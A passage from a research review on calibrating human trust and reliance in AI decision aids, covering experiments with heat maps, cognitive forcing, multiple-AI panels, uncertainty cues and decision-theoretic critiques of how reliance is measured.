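*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK. Participants looked at 15 skin lesions, each with a melanoma score from an AI, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a heat map. Before starting, some participants saw no example predictions, while others saw confident examples, unconfident examples or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could change the AI's prediction a great deal.

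People who learned about this weakness trusted the predictions more than people who had seen no examples (about 73 versus 67 on a scale from 0 to 100). The examples, rather than the disclosure of the weakness, could account for this difference, because trust ratings did not differ significantly between people who learned about the weakness and people who saw the same kinds of example without hearing about it.

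How well participants' trust matched the AI's performance depended far more on which 15 lesions they happened to see than on the introduction. Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, perhaps because participants had too little experience to learn from. Ventura and colleagues measured only ratings. Participants never had to decide whether to follow the AI, so the experiment can't show whether explaining the AI's limits affects reliance.

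### Making people think first

Other methods change only when people see the information. Psychologists call them cognitive forcing, because they interrupt people who would otherwise accept an answer quickly. The software might hide its advice until the user has answered or asked for it, or make the user wait. These methods affect how much trust leads people to rely on a system, since someone who trusts it may still notice a reason to reject its answer if she has already thought about the case.

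In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three forcing designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did, but people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The forcing designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

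As with trust scores, a vendor that chose designs by users' ratings would tend to discard those that best reduced over-reliance. A hospital could overrule its staff's preferences, but radiologists who dislike a forced pause may get around it, for example by entering an arbitrary answer just to see the software's.

Most experiments on other methods already ask people for their own answer first, which is a mild form of cognitive forcing. Delaying the advice might therefore help more in software that now shows it immediately.

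Forcing people to think about every case also wastes effort when the AI is usually right. Ma and colleagues' adaptive workflow made people answer first only when they were more likely than the AI to be right, and it had the highest accuracy of their designs. A radiologist with forty scans left to read would find it much easier to pause on five well-chosen ones than on all of them.

### Asking several AIs

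A user can ask several AI systems the same question. If they agree, she has some reason to trust the answer more, provided the systems don't all make the same mistakes.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. They answered once, read each AI's prediction with a short written explanation, then answered again.

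People were more accurate with three AIs than with one in two of the three tasks. Their accuracy rose from about 71% to 74% on the income task and from 64% to 68% on the dating task, but did not change significantly on the reoffending task. Five AIs did not significantly improve accuracy over one in any task. Even with three AIs, people on the dating task were slightly less accurate than any of the AIs alone.

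People followed advice much more often when the AIs agreed, even when the advice was wrong. In the income task with three AIs, RAIR (how often people switched to right advice when they had been wrong) was 46% when the AIs disagreed and 90% when they were unanimous. RSR (how often people kept a right answer against wrong advice) fell from 60% to 21%. Someone who switches at random has a RAIR and RSR that add up to 100%. Here the sums were 106% when the AIs disagreed and 111% when they were unanimous, and in the other two tasks they ranged from 91% to 106%. These sums are rough because they combine averages across participants, but they suggest that people could hardly tell right from wrong advice once they knew how many AIs agreed.

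Unanimity could still improve decisions because the AIs were more accurate when they all agreed. People were sensible to follow them more in those cases, even though this meant also following them when they were all wrong. Agreement works much like a confidence score, and its value depends on how independent the AIs are. In the used-car experiment described earlier, agreement between two assessments was no evidence that the advice was right, but people followed the advice anyway.

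When four of the five AIs agreed and one disagreed, their advice still improved people's accuracy, and in the tasks on reoffending and dating, people followed the majority less than when all five agreed. When the AIs split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy in any task. Some participants described disagreement among the AIs as confusing.

In a further experiment with 88 people, Tsuchiya and Baba gave three AIs human names, photographs and a conversational style, which made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance. They are more concerned about an "artificial majority", because anyone who wants to steer users can run many copies of an AI far more easily than they can recruit many human advisers.

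### Uncertainty cues in language models

A chatbot usually gives no confidence score, and its wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones, so designers have tried to show uncertainty in the text itself. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested three such methods with 400 people, using law school reasoning questions and estimates of quantities in images. One method added a disclaimer, another highlighted uncertain parts of the answer, and the third gave the reasoning but left the user to draw the conclusion.

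These methods reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. People accepted wrong advice less often but did not become consistently better at choosing which advice to accept. In some conditions, they also became more confident after making the wrong decision about whether to rely on the model.

Tsuchiya and Baba cite evidence that excessive agreement and over-reliance decrease when a model uses phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." These phrases would help users tell right answers from wrong ones only if they appeared more often in the wrong ones. If a model used them in every answer, they would work like a general disclaimer, and users might soon stop noticing them.

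### Which methods improve discrimination

Of the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported that interventions had a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five reported a negative effect and six reported no explicit effect. Cognitive forcing and second opinions were among the methods with a positive effect, while showing the AI's uncertainty was among those with no explicit effect.

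This count is weak evidence for or against any method. Several entries, including cognitive forcing and showing uncertainty, are each based on a single study. The negative group includes circumstances that designers would not use to calibrate trust, such as a difficult task or a poor first impression of the AI. The count also gives large and barely detectable effects the same weight.

The individual experiments are more informative. The method with the best evidence of helping people tell right advice from wrong compares the user's chance of being correct with the AI's. People followed wrong advice less often, with no measurable drop in how often they followed right advice. But this evidence comes from one experiment with lay people on one task, and only one of the three designs clearly did better than a confidence display.

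Confidence scores and panels of AIs can help users tell when to rely on the AI, but only if they separate cases where the AI will do better from cases where the user will. A panel of three AIs apparently did this well enough to help in two of three tasks. The confidence scores in Zhang and colleagues' study did not do it well enough to help, although participants responded to them as designers would hope.

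Warnings about miscalibrated confidence and the methods that Bo and colleagues tested on language models mostly changed how much advice people followed. Forced reflection clearly reduces over-reliance, but that alone doesn't show that people reject correct advice less often than wrong advice. Ventura and colleagues' experiment measured no decisions, so it can't show whether introducing people to a model's limits changes how much advice they follow or helps them tell correct advice from wrong.

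A method that only lowers reliance can still help where people rely on a system too much overall, or where following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. But Guo and colleagues found that most of the loss in the experiment they reanalysed came from people following the AI in the wrong cases, and a general warning would do little to correct that.

### What the AI Act requires

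The AI Act's provision on automation bias, in Article 14, is closer to a warning than to a demand that people get better at telling correct output from incorrect output. The article also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' capacities and limits and interpret their output correctly.

These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing whether someone is creditworthy, and the later one to AI in products already regulated by other EU safety laws.

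In Li and colleagues' experiment, most participants knew that their AI was overconfident, but their decisions were no more accurate, so awareness alone may not help much. The experiment is only indirect evidence about Article 14, because knowing that software has a fault is different from knowing that one tends to accept its answers. But a bank that wants to know whether its loan officers oversee a system well will have to compare how they respond to the system's right and wrong recommendations, since asking whether they have heard of automation bias won't reveal this.

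## The proposal to judge explanations by their usefulness

In *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020) recommend that researchers who test explanations replace trust, their usual measure, with utility, which is how much better people do a task with the explanation than without it. A bank does something similar when it compares how its loan officers respond to right and wrong recommendations, because it measures what they do with the advice and not how they feel about the system. Davis and colleagues expect people to come to trust a system that helps them, so designers need not aim for trust directly.

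### How researchers came to link explanations with trust

Davis and colleagues think researchers measure trust largely out of habit. They trace the habit to early recommender systems, which suggested things a consumer might like. Their engineers understood these systems and could debug them like any other code, but had to persuade sceptical customers and companies to use them. In 2000, Herlocker and others tested which explanations made consumers more willing to accept recommendations. Five years later, Bilgic and Mooney wrote that users had to trust and accept a system's recommendations to benefit from them. By 2006, Pu and Chen were studying "trust-inducing interfaces".

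This was a sensible aim for engineers who knew that their system worked. With neural networks, they lost that certainty. In a 2012 image recognition competition, a network called AlexNet left the right label out of its five best guesses only 15.3% of the time. Researchers could see that such networks performed well, but they didn't know why or how to improve them. As Davis and colleagues put it, the researchers were in the same position as the suspicious customers, and they began to develop explanations for their own use.

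DARPA's announcement of its explainable AI programme in August 2016 brought the phrase "appropriate trust" into common use among researchers. Around the same time, the European Union announced that its General Data Protection Regulation would take effect in 2018. According to Davis and colleagues, the regulation required companies to be able to explain certain automated decisions about consumers. Researchers started testing explanations of neural networks on the public, and many came to agree that trust should match what a system can do.

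The early history may be less one-sided than this account suggests. Bilgic and Mooney's 2005 paper is subtitled "Satisfaction vs. Promotion", so at least some researchers already distinguished between serving users and persuading them.

### The argument against measuring trust

Davis and colleagues argue that an explanation, like a chart, is valuable only if it tells someone something useful. Researchers can test a model by comparing its answers with the right ones, such as biopsy results. But when software scores a patch of tissue at 82 and explains the score with a heat map, researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare the map with. Davis and colleagues conclude that researchers have to judge the heat map by what it does for the people who use it.

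An explanation might change how much people trust a system, but Davis and colleagues consider trust a poor measure of the explanation. They think trust should grow slowly, as people use a system and find it reliable and helpful. A questionnaire at the end of a one-hour experiment can't measure this. They call designing explanations to raise trust "metric hacking" because they suspect it would bypass this process and hide what the system can really do.

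They find even appropriate trust insufficient. They accept that it is more objective than trust alone, and that it is good for people to distrust an inaccurate model. But they think trust is already an ambiguous idea, and that applying it to networks nobody fully understands adds too many layers of abstraction for good science. They want researchers to test falsifiable hypotheses, predictions that an experiment could prove wrong, such as "Radiologists miss fewer cancers when they see the heat map." They would measure trust only in long-term studies of people using the whole system in real conditions.

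The claim that no correct explanation exists is somewhat too strong. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) generated artificial images with biases they had chosen, so they knew which attributes mattered to their model and could check whether people found them. Researchers also have several tests of whether a heat map reflects a model's behaviour, but these tests check different things. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out that the same method may pass some and fail others.

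The conclusion doesn't depend on this claim, because an explanation can be correct but useless. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a heat map that correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram. If the radiologist had already found the lesion and learns nothing from the map about the diagnosis or what to do next, the map hasn't helped her.

Hypotheses about trust can also be falsifiable. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* proposes varying how trustworthy a model is, and such an experiment could show that an explanation doesn't help people adjust their trust to match. A better reason for measuring utility is that decisions may not improve even when trust becomes better calibrated. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, confidence scores improved calibration without improving decisions.

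Trust ratings can also miss effects that show up in behaviour. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people used a 97% accurate classifier whose explanations were either truthful or random. They reported similar trust in both cases but followed the classifier's advice more often when the explanations were truthful. *LEAFAGE* (2018) found the opposite pattern with explanations of predictions about houses. People who saw similar houses as examples rated the system as more transparent and competent than people who saw no explanation did, but they did not score significantly higher on an objective test.

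### Five uses and three kinds of user

An explanation is useful only for a particular purpose, so researchers first have to decide who will use it and why. Davis and colleagues distinguish developers, who build a model, from end users, who choose and apply it. They call people affected by its decisions "imposed users", such as a patient whose scan the model analyzes or someone applying for a loan. The table gives one possible experiment for each of the five uses they describe.

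| Use | Main users | What participants do |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging and validating a model | Developers | Say why the model got a case wrong, when the researchers already know the reason |
| Choosing a model | Developers and end users | Pick which of two models will do better on new data |
| Understanding a model | All three | Predict what the model will do with a new case |
| Working with a model | End users | Accept or reject the model's answers |
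| Challenging a decision | Imposed users | Work out what would have to change for a better outcome |

An explanation may be useful for one purpose but not another. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan applicant and lists her outstanding debt as the main reason. She learns that paying off some of the debt might help, but the explanation may not help the loan officer judge whether the rejection was right. In an experiment on contesting decisions, participants would also have to say whether the change needed for approval is reasonable. An applicant can reduce her debt, but if she would have to change her race to be approved, the explanation has revealed a bias.

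Heat maps have mostly failed to help people decide which advice to follow, but they did better in a test of whether they help people understand an AI's strategy. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested 240 lay people on leaves from two plant families that they couldn't tell apart by shape. The AI had found a way to tell them apart, and three of the heat-map methods helped people discover how it did so.

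*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016) reports an early experiment on choosing a model. Participants chose between two versions of a program that classified messages. The researchers trained one version on data from which they had removed many of the clues that would not work elsewhere. The other version scored higher on the standard test, so anyone who went by accuracy would have picked the wrong one. Participants were good at identifying the better version, but they all saw explanations of some kind, so the experiment can't show how well people would have chosen from the two programs' answers alone.

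Sixt and colleagues made that kind of comparison when they asked 240 people to find a model's biases. Their simplest method showed people a range of images with the model's answers. It worked better than concept-based explanations, which try to describe a model using features people can recognise. It did about as well as counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model to answer differently. People did identify some attributes more accurately with the counterfactuals. Without the simple method as a baseline, the researchers might have credited the concept-based explanations with what people can learn from examples alone.

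### A worked experiment

In what Davis and colleagues call the "gold standard" experiment, everyone does the same task, but some people, chosen at random, do it without the explanation. Davis and colleagues suggest comparing up to four conditions: the person alone, the machine alone, the two together, and the two together with the explanation.

Suppose researchers at the hospital select 100 scans for which they know the right answer. They run the software on the scans and randomly divide 150 radiologists into three groups of 50. The results below are invented.

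| Condition | Average number right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 80 |
| Software alone | 90 |
| Radiologist and software | 85 |
| Radiologist, software and heat map | 88 |

The researchers compare the last two rows to find out whether the heat map is useful. Radiologists who saw it got three more scans right on average. If individual scores have a standard deviation of five points, the 95% confidence interval for this gain is about one to five points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

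The heat map helps, but the software alone still gets two more scans right than radiologists who use it with the heat map. Davis and colleagues say such a result would indicate that the system should be fully automated. Neither a comparison of the last two rows alone nor a trust questionnaire would have revealed that the software does better by itself. The hospital might still keep its radiologists, because the scores don't show who is responsible for errors or whether the software will work on the next scanner. If it keeps them, it should give them the heat map.

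Utility can also mean saving time or effort. Suppose the heat map made no difference to accuracy but cut the average reading time from 60 seconds to 45. A radiologist could then read 80 scans in an hour instead of 60. Davis and colleagues suggest counting how many correct judgements people make in a limited time. They also suggest measuring the cost and the number of wrong paths explored when doctors work towards a diagnosis.

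### The leaf study

Davis and colleagues take their real example from an experiment in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020). Dustin Arendt is an author of both papers. In the experiment, 33 staff members of an American national laboratory played assistant botanists. They saw one leaf at a time, along with a species suggested by a classifier, and decided whether to follow the suggestion. The classifier chose among ten species and was 71% accurate. The researchers left out the condition in which people work alone because most people can't identify leaves by themselves.

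The explanations showed similar leaves from the classifier's training data, grouped or linked by species. The leaves appeared either as black-and-white photographs or as "rose charts", circular diagrams of the 14 measurements that the classifier used. Participants worked through sets of 27 leaves with each kind of explanation and without explanations. After each decision, they learned whether the classifier had been right. It was right on 20 of the 27 leaves in each set, so someone who always followed it would make a good decision 74% of the time.

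Without explanations, people did about as well as the classifier alone, which Davis and colleagues interpret as a sign of over-trust. With either kind of explanation they made more good decisions, and with photographs their decisions were nearly perfect. The photographs helped much more than the rose charts, even though the charts reflected the classifier's working more closely. This supports judging explanations by their effects. It also fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when people can verify the answer, because anyone can compare a leaf with labelled photographs.

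The results are less impressive as a measure of how well people identified leaves. Participants made a good decision if they followed a right suggestion or rejected a wrong one, and they didn't have to name the species when they rejected a suggestion. Someone who made no mistakes would finish with 20 leaves correctly named and seven unnamed. This is useful if an expert can identify the other seven, but the classifier alone would have named the same 20. Davis and colleagues treat the study as strong evidence of benefit because people with explanations outperformed both baselines, but the classifier was scored on naming leaves and people only on judging its suggestions.

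The photographs taught people about leaves as well as about the classifier. To separate these effects, researchers could give another group labelled photographs chosen without reference to the classifier's reasoning. If that group did equally well, the benefit would come from having labelled photographs to consult. This might not matter to a hospital, but it would matter to a researcher who wanted to know whether explaining the model had helped.

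### Persuasion that looks like usefulness

A higher score with an explanation doesn't prove people got better at spotting errors, because the radiologists in the invented experiment could have gained three points just by accepting more of the software's answers. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the AI's accuracy to people's. Davis and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, because they say their accept-or-reject experiment can show a benefit only if people alone do worse than the machine.

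The next table shows two ways in which a heat map could have raised the score from 85 to 88.

| | Right when the software was right (90 scans) | Right when the software was wrong (10 scans) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heat map | 81 | 4 | 85 |
| Persuasive heat map | 87 | 1 | 88 |
| Informative heat map | 83 | 5 | 88 |

The persuasive heat map leads radiologists to accept nearly all of the AI's answers, while the informative one makes them slightly better at both accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. The two heat maps are equally useful by the total score.

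Now suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the software gets only 60 of every 100 scans right. If the radiologists respond to its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they will get 70 scans right without a heat map, about 75 with the informative one and 62 with the persuasive one. The persuasive heat map, which raised accuracy by three points in the experiment, now lowers it by eight.

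A vendor that optimised total scores in such experiments could therefore end up with the same kind of persuasive explanation as one that optimised trust. Davis and colleagues could reply that researchers should measure utility again whenever conditions change, but a hospital can't run a trial with 150 radiologists every time it replaces a scanner. Separating the results of the first trial according to whether the software was right takes much less work.

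A design in Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, does this. The paper reports on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, where participants designed experiments that other researchers could reuse. In this one, nurses would choose which of ten patients should get the only free intensive care bed. They would first decide alone, then see an AI's ranking of the patients by urgency, with or without an explanation. The AI would be right in 80% of the decisions, and the researchers would report how well the nurses did when it was right, when it was wrong, and overall. The paper presents this as a plan and gives no results.

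Separating the results in this way amounts to measuring appropriate reliance. Davis and colleagues acknowledge the overlap when they write that the accept-or-reject task "effectively calibrates the users' appropriate trust in the model". Yang and colleagues go further and call the share of good decisions "appropriate trust". Davis and colleagues therefore cite, as an example of measuring utility, a study that set out to measure appropriate trust, which they consider insufficient. Yang and colleagues also reported over-trust and under-trust separately. Photographs reduced both, so they did more than persuade people to follow the classifier.

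For people who work with a model's advice, utility and calibration are less opposed than Davis and colleagues' argument suggests. In a hospital, utility measures whether decisions got better. The way staff rely on the advice helps show why, and whether the improvement is likely to last if the software gets worse. Utility and calibration are easier to separate in other uses. For example, a developer looking for a fault in a model has no advice to accept or reject, so researchers can measure only whether the explanation helped her find the fault.

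### When an experiment finds no difference

Davis and colleagues say that finding no significant difference between people with and without an explanation falsifies the hypothesis that the explanation is useful. This is a mistake, because a small experiment can easily miss a real benefit.

Suppose the hospital had tested ten radiologists in each group instead of 50 and found the same gain of three points. The 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of nearly two points to a gain of nearly eight. The difference would not be significant, so the heat map would have failed by Davis and colleagues' rule. But the best estimate of its benefit would be the same as in the larger experiment, and the results would be compatible with a large improvement.

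Researchers can still test a falsifiable hypothesis if they decide in advance how large a gain would be worth having. Suppose the hospital considers a gain under two points too small to justify the cost. It then tests 400 radiologists in each group and finds a gain of half a point, with an interval from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of 1.2. The whole interval is below two points, so the hospital can reasonably conclude that this heat map isn't worth buying. The experiment with ten radiologists in each group would not justify that conclusion.

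Yang and colleagues already do this in part. They report confidence intervals and effect sizes because they consider significance tests too limited, so even the main example Davis and colleagues give doesn't follow their rule.

### Laboratory tasks and real work

An explanation that helps people in a laboratory may not help them at work. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, which sorts evaluations into three levels. At the most realistic level, experts do their real job. Below that, lay people do a simplified version, and at the lowest level, researchers calculate a score without participants. The leaf study belongs at the middle level. Its participants also learned at once whether the classifier was right, whereas a radiologist may wait a year to find out about a missed cancer.

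Researchers call the simplified version a proxy task because it stands in for the real one. In 2020, Buçinca and colleagues warned that both proxy tasks and people's own ratings can be misleading in evaluations of explainable AI. One experiment that Davis and colleagues propose tests people's understanding of a model by asking them to predict its answers. This could mislead in the same way if researchers used it for the wrong purpose. For example, a radiologist who learned that the software flags nearly all dense tissue could predict its flags very accurately without knowing which of the flagged women had cancer.

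The best defence of Davis and colleagues is that they insist the task must fit the explanation's purpose. A prediction task then suits a developer who wants to know how a model behaves, but researchers should not use it to test whether an explanation will help a radiologist make better decisions. But experiments with experts are slow and expensive, so researchers look for substitutes.

Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that researchers should test whether an automatic measure predicts how well explanations help people with the real task. Suppose a score rates how stable a heat map is when the image changes slightly. Researchers could calculate it for ten heat-map methods and measure how well radiologists decide with each. If the methods with higher scores led to better decisions, developers could use the score to screen an eleventh method before testing it on people. If not, they would know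 that stability is a poor guide for this task. Moshkovitz and colleagues intend such scores to complement tests with people, not to replace them completely.

### Whether people will use what helps them

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* notes that trust affects whether people adopt a system. Participants in an experiment see an explanation because the researchers show it to them, but people at work may switch it off.

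Suppose one heat map improves accuracy by three points when radiologists use it, but only a third of them do. Another improves accuracy by two points, and nine in ten use it. Across the department, the first raises average accuracy by one point and the second by 1.8, even though the first would have done better in a laboratory experiment.

This objection shows that researchers should count adoption as part of utility. The hospital could offer the heat map to half its radiologists and compare the two halves, including those who never turn it on. If radiologists don't trust the explanation enough to use it, the comparison will show little benefit. A trust questionnaire could then help the hospital find out why. If radiologists distrusted the colours, for example, a designer could change them and repeat the test. The hospital would still judge the heat map by the cancers its radiologists found.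 Davis and colleagues could accept this, since they approve of measuring trust in long studies of whole systems.

Their expectation that utility will lead to trust is harder to defend. In the leaf study, feedback on whether the classifier was right strongly affected people's reported trust, which is some evidence that trust follows experience. But Dietvorst and colleagues found that people often abandon a better algorithm after seeing its mistakes. People also tend to dislike the forcing designs that most reduce over-reliance. They may take time to trust a useful system, and some may never like it. Designers therefore have a reason to monitor trust after they have established that a system is useful, since otherwise they may not learn that people are about to abandon it.

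### Trust as one measure among several

Later proposals have mostly kept trust but given it a smaller role. In 2023, Robert Hoffman and others published a set of measures for explainable AI that covers the quality of the explanation, users' satisfaction, mental model of the system, curiosity and trust, and how well the person and the AI perform together. Researchers who use the whole set can see when an explanation does well on some measures but not others, for example when it leaves people satisfied but no better at the task. Stumpf and colleagues caution that Hoffman's trust questionnaire tends to include concepts other than trust.

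Their own report keeps performance, reliance and self-reported trust separate, and notes that there is no distinct measure of trust. The measures that matter depend on the purpose. When experts use explanations to improve a model, the report recommends comparing the model's improvement with and without them, and treats changes in trust as secondary.

The report's advice on auditing is less convincing. It lists self-reported trust among the most important measures when auditors use explanations to check a system, on the grounds that auditors should believe they trust the system. But if an explanation reveals that hiring software discriminates against women, it should lower the auditor's trust. A better measure would be whether auditors find faults that researchers have planted in some systems and clear the systems that have none.

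Moshkovitz and colleagues are closer to Davis and colleagues. They want tests with people to measure whether explanations improve performance on a specific task, regardless of how plausible or satisfying people find them. In their checklist for new papers, they ask for falsifiable claims and a clear real-world use, and they give "helps trust" as an example of a vague claim. Unlike Davis and colleagues, they also ask researchers to show that an explanation matches the model's behaviour, except when users only want to know whether to rely on a particular answer.

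They also consider the objection that explanation methods may improve by trial and error, as neural networks did before anyone had a theory of them. They reply that neural network researchers could tell when they were making progress because the predictions got better. Researchers developing explanations have no comparably clear signal, so producing more methods may only add to the confusion. Measuring utility would provide such a signal for each task, which is perhaps the best general argument for it.

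Few researchers in machine learning test their explanations on people. Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 papers on explainability from recent editions of three leading conferences. About 77% proposed a new method, and 56% claimed to test whether explanations match the model, but only 11% included a study with users. These figures are approximate because a language model did the counting, and its answers matched the researchers' on 88% of the 25 they checked. The count also excludes conferences on human-computer interaction, where studies with users are more common.

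Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Twenty said they wanted to increase trust, but only four had run a study with users. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check whether an explanation was any good. Yet 26 reported that the explanations had helped moderately or significantly. People who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey. And because so few had run user studies, most had little evidence that the benefit they reported was real.

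## Decisions for which calibrated trust is hard to define

A hospital can test whether a heat map helps its radiologists because biopsies eventually show who had cancer. Many decisions have no comparable test. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that calibrating trust makes sense only when a decision has a known right answer, a stable standard and a fixed set of options. They add that researchers now apply the idea far more widely.

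One example is a hiker who reaches a fork in an unfamiliar trail. Fog hides both paths and a thunderstorm is approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures his head. He trusted a tool that was right about the distance and followed correct advice, so by most of the usual measures he relied on it appropriately.

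### Small worlds and large worlds

Benk and Sokol borrow decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, people can list the possible states of the world and the consequences of each option. They face risk if they also know the probabilities, as in a lottery, and ambiguity if they don't know them but could find out. In a large-world problem, nobody can complete the list, however much data they collect. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found the standard theory of maximising expected utility, thought it would be "ridiculous" to apply the theory to large-world problems.

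Whether a patch of tissue is cancer is a small-world question. But suppose the software correctly flags a small tumour in a frail 86-year-old woman, and the tumour may never trouble her. The software's accuracy at finding tumours is little help in deciding whether to treat it, because the decision depends on how she weighs the chance of a longer life against the burden of surgery, and she may not have made up her mind.

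Calibration needs a right answer, a stable standard and a fixed set of options, and such decisions can lack all three. Without a right answer, the system's errors cannot be counted. The standard can change because advice can change what people want. A patient who discusses her options with a chatbot may come to care more about survival rates simply because the chatbot mentioned them first, and its advice will then look better to her than it would have before. The options may not be fixed either. The hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, looked for higher ground, turned back or asked a more experienced hiker.

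Jacovi and colleagues' idea of contracts addresses part of the hiking example. The hiker had good reason to trust the tool to find the shorter path, but not the safer one. A rescue service with long records might estimate how often people get hurt on each path in a storm, so the boundary between small and large worlds isn't sharp. But somebody has to think of shelter before they can include it in a contract or a database, and calibrating trust in the tool's answer doesn't help anyone think of it.

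### Delegation and the levels of a decision

Benk and Sokol also use Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's work on "second-order" decisions, which are decisions about how to decide. The hiker could follow a rule, such as always taking the fastest route in rain. He could use a mental shortcut, stick to a routine, apply a loose standard such as "be sensible", or presume that a path is safe until he sees otherwise. He could also take a small, reversible step, pick a path at random, or delegate the choice.

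Following an AI's recommendation is a form of delegation. Asking whether the hiker's trust is calibrated means asking whether the tool is a good delegate, but leaves out whether he should delegate at all. He might have done better to walk down the left path for five minutes and come back if he saw no shelter.

Benk and Sokol therefore distinguish three levels at which an AI could help:

- **Choice:** which of the available options is best?
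- **Strategy:** which way of deciding suits the situation?
- **Structure:** which goals, options and criteria matter?

Most decision-support systems recommend a choice, which the person approves or rejects. A tool that helped structure the decision might instead ask the hiker whether he cared more about speed or shelter, and remind him that he could wait. Benk and Sokol don't test such a tool. They cite the view that a decision is nearly trivial once it has been structured. That may be true for the hiker, but it is wrong about radiology, where the radiologist already knows her options and the hard part is reading the scan.

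### What a study needs before it can call a decision bad

One reply is that calibration only needs a better formal basis, such as Guo and colleagues' comparison of people with an ideally rational decision maker, but that comparison requires known payoffs. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that any study needs known payoffs to conclude that people decided badly. Researchers must tell participants what might happen, what they can do and how each result will be scored, and give them enough information to work out how likely each result is.

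Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with a choice about booking a flight that may be delayed. In one version, a participant who books gains $0.50 if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is delayed. If she doesn't book, she loses $0.50 if the flight is on time and gains $0.80 if it is delayed. She should book only if the chance of a delay is below about 36%, the point at which booking and not booking have the same expected payoff. If both mistakes lost the same amount and both correct choices earned the same amount, the threshold would be 50%. With a 40% chance of delay, she should therefore book under the equal payoffs but not under the unequal ones. If researchers never told her the payoffs, they can't say which choice was a mistake.

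Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as over-reliance. Only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one condition. Many published claims that people rely on AI irrationally are therefore weaker than they look. The measured effects can still be valid. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show that an AI made people more accurate even if nobody stated the payoffs.

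Guo and colleagues call research on people who bring their own goals to a decision "descriptive", and say researchers should not use it to judge how well those people decide. Benk and Sokol welcome the evidence that experiments are underspecified but reject this conclusion because it excludes the large-world decisions that interest them most. They think Guo and colleagues' framework works only once someone has defined the decision problem.

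Hullman and colleagues allow other standards, provided that researchers justify them as rigorously as decision theory. Benk and Sokol don't yet have such a standard. They suggest judging a decision by how well its structure reflects the person's goals and whether the strategy was appropriate, but admit that this is difficult. Most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success after his head injury, however well he had reasoned. Experienced hikers might also disagree about whether walking on in a storm was an appropriate strategy, and it is hard to see how they would settle that without using outcomes.

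### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a way to support decisions without recommending anything. He imagines two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most AI decision support behaves like Bluster and should behave more like Prudence.

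His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses, without ranking them. If the doctor considers basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and against it (the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). She can then examine another diagnosis in the same way.

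Miller bases this on research showing that experts often reach a likely answer by intuition and then test it. In Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. A system that gives reasons only for its own answer is little help with that search.

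Miller's tool gives a doctor no recommendation to accept blindly, but she still has to trust the tool. If it wrongly leaves melanoma off the shortlist, or misses a sign that counts against her first idea, she may make the wrong diagnosis without having followed any advice. Her trust in the evidence it presents therefore needs to be calibrated.

Experiments so far give mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that people decided more accurately and relied less on the AI with evidence for and against each hypothesis than with recommendations, though under-reliance rose slightly. But Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found no significant difference in accuracy when 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. People who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, compared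 with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

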